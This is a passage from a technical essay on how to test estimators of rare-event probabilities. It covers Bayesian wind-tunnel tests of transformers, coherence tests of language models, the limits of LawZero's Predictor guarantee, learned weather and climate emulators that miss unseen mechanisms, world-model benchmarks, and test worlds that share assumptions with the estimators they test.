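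*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to check inference for the observed data. It draws the true worlds from the posterior given those data instead of from the prior. This concentrates the test on relevant worlds, but it would not help with the faulty sampler, which would never supply a dangerous world to test.

### Neural networks against exact posteriors

Some worlds are simple enough that the exact posterior has a formula. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) call these worlds Bayesian wind tunnels in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, and use them to test whether neural networks reason like exact Bayesian learners. In one, the generator draws a secret code that matches each of 20 inputs with a different output, and reveals the matches one at a time. After k matches, the exact posterior gives equal probability to each of the 20 − k unused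 outputs. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, so a network can't memorise them.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a small transformer on this task and compared the entropy of its predictions with the exact value. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, with 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for a fair coin toss. The average error was 0.003 bits over 2,000 new codes. In another wind tunnel, where a hidden state moves among five values and gives off noisy signals, the error was 0.000075 bits on sequences as long as those in training. It rose to 0.029 bits, nearly 400 times as much, on sequences two and a half times as long.

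Errors in tiny probabilities hardly affect these scores. If a network gives a probability of one in a billion to an event whose exact probability is one in a million, the entropy changes by only about 0.00002 bits.

Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, made the learner choose between whole classes of hypotheses. Half of the time, their generator picks a rotation, which shifts all the numbers from 0 to 15 by the same amount and wraps around at the end. Otherwise it picks any one-to-one code at random. There are 16 rotations and about 2 × 10¹³ codes. The first match fits some rotation whatever the code. A rotation then makes the second match certain, while a random code gives it a probability of 1/15. After five matches that fit a rotation, the odds in its favour are

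15 × 14 × 13 × 12 = 32,760 to 1.

The exact posterior then gives each of the ten unused outputs that don't fit the rotation a probability of about 2.8 in a million. These are rare events with exactly known probabilities, but Dalal and colleagues scored average errors instead of the predictions for these events. By the fifth match, their small transformer's entropy was within 0.02 bits of the exact value. Even with an error that small, the transformer could give the ten outputs about fifty times their correct probability. A larger transformer's errors were below 0.0001 bits at late positions.

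The small transformer never learned to recognise rotations when the generator gave the numbers new random labels in every episode, even though each episode came with a key. A network 112 times larger did hardly any better. After five matches, a learner that mistakes a rotation for a random code gives each unused output a probability of 1/11, which is about 33,000 times too high for the ten wrong outputs. The labels would make no difference to an exact Bayesian learner. The transformer succeeded when the random labels stayed the same in every episode. It also succeeded with changing labels when the pattern required no arithmetic, as with codes that swap symbols in pairs.

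Dalal and colleagues also gave these tasks to leading language models. The models responded to evidence in roughly the right way, but their errors were about 55 times as large as those of the specially trained transformers. This figure is rough because it relies on small samples and only the five most likely outputs.

### Coherence without accuracy

For most real questions, nobody can compute the exact posterior. A tester can still check whether a learner's probabilities agree with one another, a property called coherence. One requirement is the law of total probability,

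P(X) = Σ P(z)·P(X | z),

where the sum runs over every possible value z of some unknown factor.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven language models on the law of total probability. In one question, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The exact probability that one source is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if that source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, then compared the model's direct answer for the overall probability with the one implied by its other answers.

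The two answers differed by an average of 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than two percentage points. The average was 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the least coherent model. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate lasting inconsistencies from random variation. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial inconsistencies that persisted across the wordings, so averaging repeated answers would not remove them.

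Potash also had the true probabilities and could therefore score accuracy separately. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were off by 0.34 in log-odds on average, about four times its average inconsistency. Part of that error came from questions that used words like "usually" in place of numbers. Within every model, less coherent answers tended to be less accurate, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning when the truth is unknown, but coherence is much weaker evidence that an answer is accurate. For example, the boiler model without frost satisfies every law of probability, yet its estimate is 25 times too low.

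Coherence also requires a learner's current prediction to equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing more data. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues developed a way to measure departures from this rule without knowing the truth (*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, 2026). They found that incoherence often changed which data a model selected, but that how harmful those changes were depended mainly on the model's accuracy.

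Coherence tests can also overlook rare events. Reason and colleagues show that a bettor can exploit an incoherent learner for a guaranteed profit of at most D/(1 + D) of its wealth, where D is the largest gap between the current and the expected future probability of any event. Suppose that a learner gives a burst a probability of one in a million today but expects its estimate to average 100 in a million after tomorrow's data. If that is its only inconsistency, D is about 0.0001, and the bettor's guaranteed profit is at most 0.01% of the learner's wealth. Potash's test covered no rare events, because it used only questions with true probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. It also counted any answer below 0.01 as 0.01.

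### LawZero's argument for accuracy

LawZero's Predictor is meant to approximate a Bayesian learner with a vast hypothesis class of causal models written as computer programs. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues assume that this class contains at least one correct model and that every model in it has a positive prior probability. They defend the first assumption by arguing that any known scientific theory can be written as a program. They also assume that the data become informative enough as they accumulate, and that every future event has a mechanism that was already at work in the past.

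Bengio and colleagues assume that, with more training, the difference between the Predictor's actual output, Q, and the exact Bayesian answer, Pₙ, shrinks to zero on nearly all queries users will make. Under this assumption, they prove that unwarranted confidence becomes rare. For any tolerance ρ, the share of queries where Q is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1, but Pₙ is more than ρ away from that same extreme, shrinks to zero.

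With ρ = 0.01, the Predictor fails if Q is below 0.005 when Pₙ is above 0.01. A Q of one in a billion when Pₙ is one in a thousand doesn't count as a failure, although the estimate is a million times too low. To cover harms with a probability of one in a million, ρ would have to be much smaller, and training would have to bring Q to within half a millionth of Pₙ. The proof shows that enough training achieves this for nearly all queries, but not how much training is enough. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some rare queries may still get overconfident answers, and these could include questions about unprecedented catastrophes.

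They suggest adding a safety margin to allow for the remaining error. But the margin has to be smaller than the risk the guardrail is meant to detect. If Q could be off by one in a thousand, a guardrail meant to keep the risk below one in a million would have to refuse every request.

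## Tests of simulators learned from data

Most learned world models are single simulators, not weighted collections of possible worlds. Developers usually judge them by how well they predict ordinary events. A simulator can do this very well and still get the probability of a catastrophe badly wrong, because small errors multiply over the steps leading to a rare event and because the training data may contain no evidence of the mechanism that causes it.

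### Small errors on a long climb

Suppose that a learner knows the rules of the random walk to level 20 but has to estimate the chance of a rise, which is 1/3, from data. It settles on 0.32. In its world model, falls are then 2.125 times as common as rises instead of twice as common, and the probability of reaching level 20 before 0 is

(2.125 − 1)/(2.125²⁰ − 1) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁷,

a third of the true 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. The longer the climb, the larger the error. For level 10 the estimate would be 1.6 times too low, and for level 30 it would be 5.5 times too low.

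After 1,250 steps, about one learner in three will have an estimate at least this far from 1/3, and those that estimate too high will make the catastrophe seem about three times as likely as it is.

A model that uses 0.32 instead of 1/3 predicts the next step almost as well. A common score for such predictions, the average logarithm of the probability given to each observed step, is about 0.06% worse, and a tester would need about 20,000 steps to be reasonably sure which model was better.

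Learning the rule still takes far fewer steps than counting catastrophes, with about 150,000 needed to estimate the probability to within 10%, compared with more than 300 million for counting. But this advantage depends on the learner having the right rule with only one number missing.

Simulators of richer worlds have far more to learn, and their errors can build up because each prediction is the starting point for the next. Li and colleagues ran four kinds of learned simulator on their physics scenes and other tasks. MoSim was relatively accurate over short runs, but its error grew exponentially with the length of the run, while the errors of the other three grew less.

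These scores compare one predicted path with one true path, which is a stricter test than estimating probabilities requires. A weather simulator can put a particular storm in the wrong place and still produce storms at the right rate. But learned simulators can also get the rates wrong. *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (2026) reports that learned simulators of molecules often become statistically inaccurate before they have run long enough to sample rare events.

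### Three barriers and a hidden cause

More data would fix the estimate for the random walk, because every step carries information about the missing number. A mechanism that has not yet operated is harder to learn. Imagine a chemical plant with three barriers against a leak. Each barrier fails on one day in 100, independently of the others. A hidden common cause also disables all three at once, with probability 10⁻⁵ a day. The plant leaks only when all three barriers are down, so the true daily probability of a leak is

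10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × (1/100)³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

A learner receives records for 10,000 days. The chance that the common cause never operates is (1 − 10⁻⁵)^10,000 ≈ 0.905, so about nine learners in ten receive records with no instance of it. Those records contain about 100 failures of each barrier and about three days on which two barriers failed together, as expected if the barriers failed independently. They contain no partial effects of the common cause either, because it always disables all three barriers.

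A learner that assumes independence multiplies three failure rates of about 1/100 to get 10⁻⁶, which is one-eleventh of the true value. Sampling noise in the three rates adds an error of only about 17%.

When a learner allows for a common cause, its estimate of that cause's probability depends on the prior, because the records show only that the cause is rare. The table gives the learner's posterior mean under three priors, with and without a day in the records on which all three barriers failed.

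| Learner | No such day | One such day |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes independence | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Common cause, uniform prior from 0 to 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Common cause, Jeffreys prior (more weight near 0 and 1) | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Common cause, exponent uniform from −9 to −3 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Without such a day, the first two priors give answers about nine and five times too high, respectively. The third gives almost exactly the right answer, but by luck. If the common cause had a probability of 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁵, the records would usually look the same and the third prior would give the same answer, which would be nine times too high. The learner that assumes independence would be nearly right in that case.

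If a learner assumes that the barriers fail independently, even observing a leak hardly changes its estimate, because the leak adds only one failure to the hundred already recorded for each barrier. The leak is still a reason to doubt the learner's model, which gives such a day only a 1% chance of appearing in the records.

As with the boiler, perfect sampling would correct none of this, and ordinary prediction scores would not reveal the problem. Leaving out the common cause lowers a model's average log score on new days by about 0.000016 a day. The usual errors in three failure rates learned from 10,000 days lower it by about 0.00015, nine times as much. A tester who chose between simulators by this score could easily prefer one with slightly better failure rates to one that includes the common cause.

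### A rule missing from a game

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) reports experiments on a similar omission. A language model received the rules of a game and some sample games, and wrote a program to simulate the game. A planning algorithm chose its moves by searching ahead in the program. The planner could use a program only if the program had correctly predicted every transition in about 40 games of random moves.

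The main game was a chess variant on a five-by-five board. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if a game lasts 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. The rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. It decides a much larger share of games between competent players, which last longer. Aguilar Martín puts this share at about half, although in a separate measurement only 27.5% of games between planners lasted 100 moves.

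A simulator without the rule passed the check with 100% accuracy. It was also correct on at least 98% of the positions that its planner visited. But against an opponent with the true rules, the planner had a win rate of 0.404, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 0.495 when both sides had the true rules. Each win rate comes from 2,400 games, and the difference is well beyond chance.

Aguilar Martín wrote that simulator by hand to isolate the effect of one missing rule. When the language model wrote programs from the incomplete rules, nine of 20 passed the check, and those nine had a win rate of 0.345. In all nine cases, the missing rule had not decided any of the games used for the check.

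The win rate understates the error in such a simulator's probabilities. Without the rule, a game that lasts 100 moves is a draw, so an estimator will put the probability that the piece count decides a game at zero, however many games it runs.

Aguilar Martín expresses the danger as a formula:

expected harm = play cost × (1 − r)ᴺ

The expected harm is the drop in win rate from playing without the rule, multiplied by the chance that the check misses the rule. That chance is (1 − r)ᴺ, where the rarity, r, is the probability that the rule decides a random game and N is the number of games in the check. The same expression gives the rule of three. With r = 0.0253, N = 40 and a drop in win rate of 0.091, the check misses the rule 36% of the time, and the expected harm is 0.091 × 0.36 ≈ 0.033. Doubling the check to 80 games reduces the harm to 0.012. If the rule decided only one random game in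 a million, a 40-game check would almost always miss it, and the expected harm would be nearly 0.091. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% would then take about three million games.

The formula treats the play cost as constant as the rule gets rarer, which was roughly true in this game. It also assumes that the language model learns any rule that appears in the sample, which was false. Aguilar Martín gave a small and a large version of GPT-5.4 the incomplete rules with 40, 120 or 200 games, and supplied new games in each round of corrections. All 120 resulting programs lacked the rule, even though it often appeared in the data. This was partly due to a flaw in the experiment, which cut its error messages short, so the language model rarely saw the correct result. After Aguilar Martín fixed this, 12 out of 12 programs still lacked the rule. Nine of them were right on about 99.9% of transitions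 and wrong only where the rule applied.

Hand-picked examples did not help either. With 54 real transitions that demonstrated the rule, the programs stalled at 95.9% accuracy. With 120 examples built from artificial positions, the larger model's accuracy fell to 0.4%. When Aguilar Martín stated the rule in words, the language model coded it correctly on the first attempt. These results cover only one family of language models. A newer one might infer the rule from examples, but no learner could infer it from a sample in which the rule never applies.

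Checking the programs on different games caught the error. When Aguilar Martín added games between competent planners, accuracy fell below 100%. In one case it fell only to 99.96%, but that was enough to reject the program.

The difference is starker in another game, Beacon. Its two players must make 16 correct moves between them to reach the final round, where each has to guess a hidden fact about the other. Random play reaches that round once in 65,536 games. Aguilar Martín wrote a simulator that was wrong about the hidden fact only in that round. It made no mistakes in 8,156 checks over 2,000 random games, but the planner using it lost all 1,200 of its games. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with one between competent planners revealed four mistakes. That game came from a planner with the true rules, which are often unavailable outside a test world.

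### Weather models that never saw a strong storm

Researchers can run a similar test on weather simulators by leaving the strongest events out of the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. They removed every sample with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above, which was a quarter of the data. For a control set, they instead removed a random quarter that included none of these storms. They trained five networks on each of five datasets: these two, the full data, and two regional variants.

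The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Networks trained on strong storms forecast these fairly well, though they underestimated their strength. Networks trained without strong storms forecast that storms would level off near the greatest strength in their training data, and that a storm already stronger than that would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from the full and control networks reached the Category 5 threshold, a central pressure below 970 hectopascals, while every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms stayed above 980.

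All the networks were about equally accurate on global weather and weaker storms, so the usual scores did not reveal the problem. A few forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms reached 970 hectopascals, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. An estimator that counted Category 5 storms in these networks would therefore return either zero or a count produced by this instability.

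Removing the strong storms of only one ocean from the training data worsened the forecasts much less. The networks could still forecast some Category 5 storms there, apparently by using what they had learned from similar storms in other oceans. The training data always included deep low-pressure systems from outside the tropics, but these did not help. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the different physics that drives those systems.

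A record flood in Dubai in April 2024 fits the same pattern. The rainfall was nearly twice the highest value for the area in the training data of three AI weather models, yet two of them, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast it accurately five days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found many equally heavy storms of the same kind elsewhere in the training data, and no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones. Accurate forecasts seem to depend on whether the training data include events with the same mechanism and similar strength from any region, even if the local record has none.

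Newer models forecast storms better than earlier ones did. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed a conventional physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. But their training data included strong cyclones, so this result doesn't show how they would handle an unfamiliar kind of event.

### Fifty thousand summers

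Forecast tests show whether a simulator can produce an extreme event, but not whether it produces such events at the right rate. Checking the rate requires knowing the event's return period, the average time between occurrences, which real records are too short to establish. *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (2026), for example, had only 45 years of ERA5 to check its return periods against. Researchers already use emulators, which are learned imitations of climate models or weather records, to estimate much rarer events. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) uses an emulator called ACE2 to do this for extreme rain and heat.

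In their cyclone paper, Sun and colleagues suggested checking emulators against very long runs of a physical climate model, treated as the true world. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, using PlaSim, a climate model simple enough to simulate 50,000 summers. They trained an emulator on 100 years of PlaSim's weather, ran it for 50,000 summers too, and compared how often each model produced week-long heat waves of a given strength over France and the American Midwest.

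The emulator's return periods were wrong even for heat waves that occur about once a decade. In France, they were right for heat waves that occur about once in 2,000 years, but only because the emulator's curve happened to cross the true one at that return period. Checking only that return period would not have revealed the emulator's errors.

With 50,000 runs, the computation error for a once-a-decade event is tiny, so almost all of the discrepancy is model error. Lancelin and colleagues eliminated this model error by applying splitting to PlaSim itself and using the emulator's forecasts only to decide which runs to copy. A bad forecast then wastes some runs but doesn't bias the estimate. With 400 runs, this method gave accurate return periods of up to 50,000 years, whereas 400 ordinary runs were accurate only up to about 50 years. Splitting with the usual score, the current temperature,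 failed beyond about 100 years, and its results wrongly implied that heat waves could get no stronger.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest events, since a once-in-50,000-years heat wave occurs only about once in the 50,000 reference summers. The method needs the physical model as well as the emulator. Lancelin and colleagues make no claim about how well PlaSim's rare heat waves match real ones.

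### How good tails can mislead

Other tests have found much better agreement in the tails, but for values at single grid points rather than for whole weather events. Kwa, Perkins and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator*, compared ten years of output from the emulator HiRO-ACEv2 with the physical model it imitates. The two had similar distributions up to the 99.9999th percentile, or one value in a million, where each value is for one place at one time on a grid with a spacing of three kilometres. A map of the whole Earth at that spacing has more than 50 million cells, so on average dozens of them would exceed the one-in-a-million level at any moment. Agreement at that level is a real achievement, but it doesn't show whether the emulator can reproduce a storm that comes once in a thousand years.

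Emulator developers also tend to report errors in the size of an extreme event, not in its probability. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) found that its emulator's extreme values were mostly within 10% of those in the climate model. If temperature departures follow a normal distribution and an emulator makes them all 10% too small, the estimated probability of a departure of four standard deviations is 4.4 in a million. The true probability is about 32 in a million, so the estimate is about seven times too low. If the departures followed an exponential distribution, which has a heavier tail, the estimate for an event with the same true probability would be about three times too low.

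An emulator may also have the right number of extreme days but arrange them wrongly. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (Zhang, 2026) compares three versions of ACE2 with their training data. Two were trained on SHiELD, a physical model whose extreme summer heat over land is 13% further above normal than in ERA5. These two reproduced most of the bias, with excesses of 9% and 10%. The version trained on ERA5 stayed within 4% of ERA5.

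Dry soil keeps heating the air for weeks, but none of the three emulators tracks soil moisture, so they largely miss this effect. In their simulated summers, the correlation between evaporation and rainfall two to four weeks earlier was only 17% to 23% as strong as in their training data.

A loss of memory can matter greatly for long events. Suppose that one day in a hundred is very hot both in the true climate and in an emulator. In the true climate a hot day is followed by another half of the time, but in the emulator only 40% of the time. The chance that a given day begins ten hot days in a row is

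0.01 × 0.5⁹ ≈ 20 in a million

in the true climate and 0.01 × 0.4⁹ ≈ 2.6 in a million in the emulator. The emulator would pass any test that counted hot days and still make the long heat wave more than seven times too rare. The correlations that Zhang measured are weak even in the original data, so the effect on real heat waves could be smaller.

Learned simulators can reproduce an unseen tail correctly if another source supplies the mechanism behind it. In *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections*, Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari (2026) used a detailed climate model as a stand-in for reality. They trained an emulator on a coarser model's simulations of past and future climate, then briefly retrained it on the detailed model's simulation of 1950 to 2015. They tested it on the detailed model's climate for 2080 to 2100, which was more than 3°C warmer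 than that model's historical climate.

The emulator matched the detailed model's distribution of heavy rain over land, including amounts beyond those in the retraining data. Extreme tropical rainfall increased by 7.7% per degree of warming in the emulator, 6.6% in the detailed model and 3% in the coarse one. The emulator had learned from the coarse model that warming brings heavier rain, and retraining corrected the size of the increase. However, the emulator occasionally produced excessively large rainfall amounts, and its extremes in individual grid cells could be off by up to 10%.

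### What world-model benchmarks measure

Several recent benchmarks test world models against known rules or known odds, which is most of what a rare-event test requires, but so far they concentrate on common outcomes. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested six video generators, which turn a starting image and a text prompt into a short clip. For each of nine chance events, such as a die roll or a roulette spin, it collected 32 clips from each generator and compared the outcomes with the true odds. The outcomes clearly differed from those odds for most combinations of generator and event. For example, every die-roll clip from Google's Veo 3.1 that could be scored showed the same number.

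The rarest outcomes in CaliBench are the two end bins of a board of pegs, each with a probability of 1 in 1,024. Thirty-two clips are too few to test even the probability of green on the roulette wheel, which is 1 in 37, because a perfect generator would produce no green in 32 spins about 42% of the time.

*PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven generators on 50 scenes, half of which had known odds, with 50 clips per scene from each generator. No generator matched the odds consistently. The lowest average error was about as large as that of a coin that should be fair but lands heads 70% of the time. Irrelevant details also affected the outcomes. For example, adding text to a picture of a peg board changed where the ball landed.

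Both benchmarks measure error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. As with squared error, rare outcomes barely affect it. Never producing a one-in-a-million outcome would add only a millionth to a generator's error.

*Beyond Visual Fidelity* (2026) uses a game with randomly moving ghosts. The game's simulator gives the exact probability of every arrangement of ghosts at the next step. The paper finds that learned models could follow the game's rules and still get those probabilities wrong. But it scores the models by total variation distance, one step at a time. *Neural noise enables accurate internal simulation of rare events* (2026) lets the experimenter control how rare the events are, but its rare events make up 6.7% to 20% of the total.

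Some other benchmarks don't score outcome probabilities. Li and colleagues use deterministic physics scenes. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* tests prediction, planning and change detection. Khan and colleagues test whether a learned set of rules can be used to distinguish likely next states from unlikely ones and to rank plans by how well they work. A survey by Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, lists worlds that involve chance and rare events among the open challenges for video world models.

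The ghost game may be the easiest of these to turn into a rare-event test because its simulator gives exact probabilities for each step. If the number of states is manageable and the player follows a fixed strategy, a tester could combine these probabilities as in any finite Markov chain to calculate the chance of a rare event, for example that all the ghosts corner the player within the first 50 moves. The tester could then run the learned model many times and count how often the same event occurs.

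## When the test world and the estimator share assumptions

The builder of a test world has to choose its distributions, causes and units of measurement, and the developer of an estimator makes many of the same choices. Both may assume, for example, that faults are independent or that loads follow a normal distribution. The estimator can then pass simply because it shares the test world's assumptions, even if they are false in the real world.

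### The inverse crime

Researchers on inverse problems call this an *inverse crime*. An inverse problem is to work out a hidden cause from its measured effects, such as the shape of an object from the sound waves it scatters. To test a method, researchers often choose a shape, compute the scattered waves, and see whether the method recovers the shape. Colton and Kress coined the term in the 1990s, in a textbook on scattering, for using the same model both to produce the data and to invert them. They considered such an inversion trivial and wanted the data to come from "a forward solver which has no connection to the inverse solver".

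*The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) examines the simplest case, with one unknown number p and one measurement d. Suppose d = p + 0.5p² and p is 0.4, so d is 0.48. A method that uses this formula will recover 0.4. A method that leaves out the squared term and assumes d = p will return 0.48, which is 20% too high. Testing only the first method would not show how much a missing term matters.

Wirgin nevertheless defended the inverse crime as a useful check. Another example involves finding a mirror's height from the wave it reflects. Heights that differ by half a wavelength give the same reading, so even a method with the exact model finds infinitely many answers. Since the model is exact, the ambiguity must come from the measurement. Wirgin resolves it by repeating the measurement at other frequencies, because only the true height stays the same across them.

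*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods for imaging with electric currents, also treats the shared-model test as a way to find faults in a program. For later tests it recommends an independent model, or at least a much finer grid that doesn't just subdivide the method's own. *AdjointFlow* (2026) includes a check of this kind. Its neural network learned to reconstruct objects from waves computed with an eighth-order numerical scheme and was tested on waves from fourth- and sixth-order schemes, which changed the data by up to 10%. All three schemes approximate the same equation, so the check covers differences in numerical accuracy but not mistakes about the physics.

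A modelling error that barely shows in ordinary data can greatly distort the estimated probability of a rare event. Suppose a river floods a town when its level reaches 4.75 standard deviations above average. A learner fits a normal distribution to 10,000 independent readings and uses it to estimate the chance of a flood. If the generator also uses a normal distribution, the true probability is about one in a million per reading, and the learner's estimate will typically be off by about 17%. Now suppose the generator uses a logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. The probability of exceeding any given level differs by at most 2.3 percentage points between the two distributions. But the probability of a flood is now about 180 in a million, so the learner's estimate will be about 180 times too low. The exploding bandit was like the first test, because the program drew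 the hidden list from the learner's own prior.

### An accidental clue

The builder of a test world can also accidentally reveal the answer. The best-documented case comes from causal discovery methods, which infer from data which variables cause which others. Researchers usually test these methods on simulated data. They draw a random network of causes, make each variable a weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise, and check how much of the network the method recovers.

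Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that in such data a variable's variance tends to grow along the causal order. If A causes B with weight w, and B has no other causes, then

variance of B = w² × variance of A + variance of the noise in B.

Benchmarks commonly draw the size of w, the weight of A's effect on B, evenly between 0.5 and 2. Two thirds of these sizes are above 1, and any size above 1 guarantees that B varies more than A. When A has no causes of its own, the noise in B raises the share of pairs in which B varies more than A to above 93%. In longer chains, each variable also gains variance from all its ancestors. Reisach and colleagues measured the share of causal paths that lead from a lower variance to a higher one. It averaged more than 0.94 in their simulations, where 0.5 would mean that variance gives no clue to causal direction.

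To test how much the variance clue helped, Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately crude method that sorts the variables by variance, then uses regression to decide which of the earlier variables affect each later one. On the raw data, it did as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading methods. The researchers then rescaled every variable to have a variance of 1, which removes the clue but leaves the causes unchanged. NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM did far worse, while another version of GOLEM improved but still did not recover the network. Kaiser and Sipos independently reported the drop for NOTEARS in the same year.

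In real data, the variance depends partly on the choice of units. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million and could move it from first to last in the sorted list. In a real protein-signalling dataset, the share of correctly ordered paths was 0.57, close to chance, and the methods that had excelled on raw simulated data showed no consistent advantage. A similar clue affected the 2019 Causality 4 Climate competition on climate data, where ordinary regression beat specialised causal methods because the size of a regression coefficient indicated whether a causal link existed.

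Rescaling the variables removes only the most obvious clue to their causal order, which is their variances. In a chain of four variables where every weight and every noise variance is 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. Rescaling doesn't change these correlations, so they still rise in the causal direction. Reisach and colleagues used this pattern to orient chains correctly more often than chance, even on rescaled data.

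A family of rare-event worlds can easily contain such a clue. Suppose a generator produces random walks whose every step rises with probability 1/3, and makes the catastrophe rarer only by raising the target level N. An estimator could learn from a few solved examples that each extra level halves the probability. It would get every world right without using any information about how the walk moves. Varying the chance of a rise between 0.25 and 0.4 would reveal this flaw. With N fixed at 20, the true probability would range from 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, but an estimator that used only N would give the same answer throughout.

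Reisach and colleagues recommend including their crude method in future benchmarks. Someone testing rare-event estimators could likewise score a simple rule that uses only superficial features, such as the number of states or the length of the log. If the rule does nearly as well as the serious estimators, those features reveal too much about the answer. A poor score is weaker evidence that the test is sound, because the rule uses only the features its designer thought of.

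### A slightly wrong equation

Removing shared assumptions means letting the learner's model differ from the world, and even a very small difference can ruin a forecast. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, demonstrated this with an imaginary pond. Let r be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The forecaster believes that next week's value will be 4r(1 − r). The true rule is

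0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³).

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in one week.

The forecaster doesn't know r exactly, so it starts from 1,024 possible values near the truth, runs the wrong rule on each, and counts how many end up in each of 32 bins. The resulting probabilities look much like those from the true rule after two or four weeks, but the two sets barely overlap after eight. By then, the forecaster gives high probability to values that do not occur and almost none to those that do. Frigg and colleagues repeated the experiment from 2,048 random starting points, and the eight-week forecasts agreed with the true probabilities for only about a quarter of them.

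Four-week forecasts were also unsafe to rely on. Frigg and colleagues imagined a casino that takes bets on the bins and sets its odds from those forecasts, so a winning £1 bet on a bin with a forecast probability of 1 in 200 pays £200. If the bin actually comes up 1 time in 50, the bet returns £4 on average. The gamblers knew no more than the casino, and each gambler bet a tenth of their money on all the bins within a fixed range of odds. Each of the 2,048 casinos started with £1 million. Most went bust within a few rounds, and the last went bust after 40.

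A real casino owner would notice the losses and change the odds, but someone who forecasts a one-in-a-million event gets no such feedback. However, the experiment concerns forecasts for a particular week, while many questions about catastrophes concern long-run frequencies. After 16 and 32 weeks, the two sets of probabilities became similar again as both approached their long-run distributions. Frigg and colleagues warn that this need not happen with other pairs of rules.

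They call the damage done by small errors in a model's equations the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect of small errors in the starting conditions. They argue that nonlinear models in general may suffer from it, and that anyone who uses such a model for prediction should have to show that the model does not. Their general argument relies on mathematical results about structural stability. A system is structurally stable if small changes to its equations change its trajectories only a little. They acknowledge that they have a plausibility argument, but no rigorous proof, for extending these results to forecast probabilities. A lack of structural stability also does not determine how soon the forecasts will go wrong, or by how much.

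Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, replied that the argument proves less about real climate models than it appears to, and that its consequences depend on how broadly one reads it. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019) questioned whether such sensitivity is common among nonlinear models, and Frigg and Smith (2022) defended the original argument. Even without a general theorem, the pond example shows that a learner whose model has tiny one-step errors can still give badly wrong probabilities. A tester therefore cannot assume that a small mismatch is harmless and has to measure its effect.

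### Inference with the wrong simulator

Many scientists can simulate random data for any parameter values but have no formula for how likely a given dataset is. Simulation-based inference lets them estimate the parameters from real data. In a common version, neural posterior estimation, a neural network trains on many simulated pairs of parameters and data. Given the real data, the trained network returns a posterior distribution over the parameters.

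A tester who checks the network on new data from the same simulator commits the inverse crime. The simulator may have no parameter setting that reproduces the real process, in which case *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) calls the simulator misspecified.

Older Bayesian methods, which use the likelihood directly, fail predictably in that case. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) explains that, with enough data, they settle on the parameters that bring the model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The answer is wrong but has a clear meaning, though it can still be useless for rare events. For the river with logistic levels, the closest normal distribution has exactly the right mean and standard deviation but makes floods 180 times too rare.

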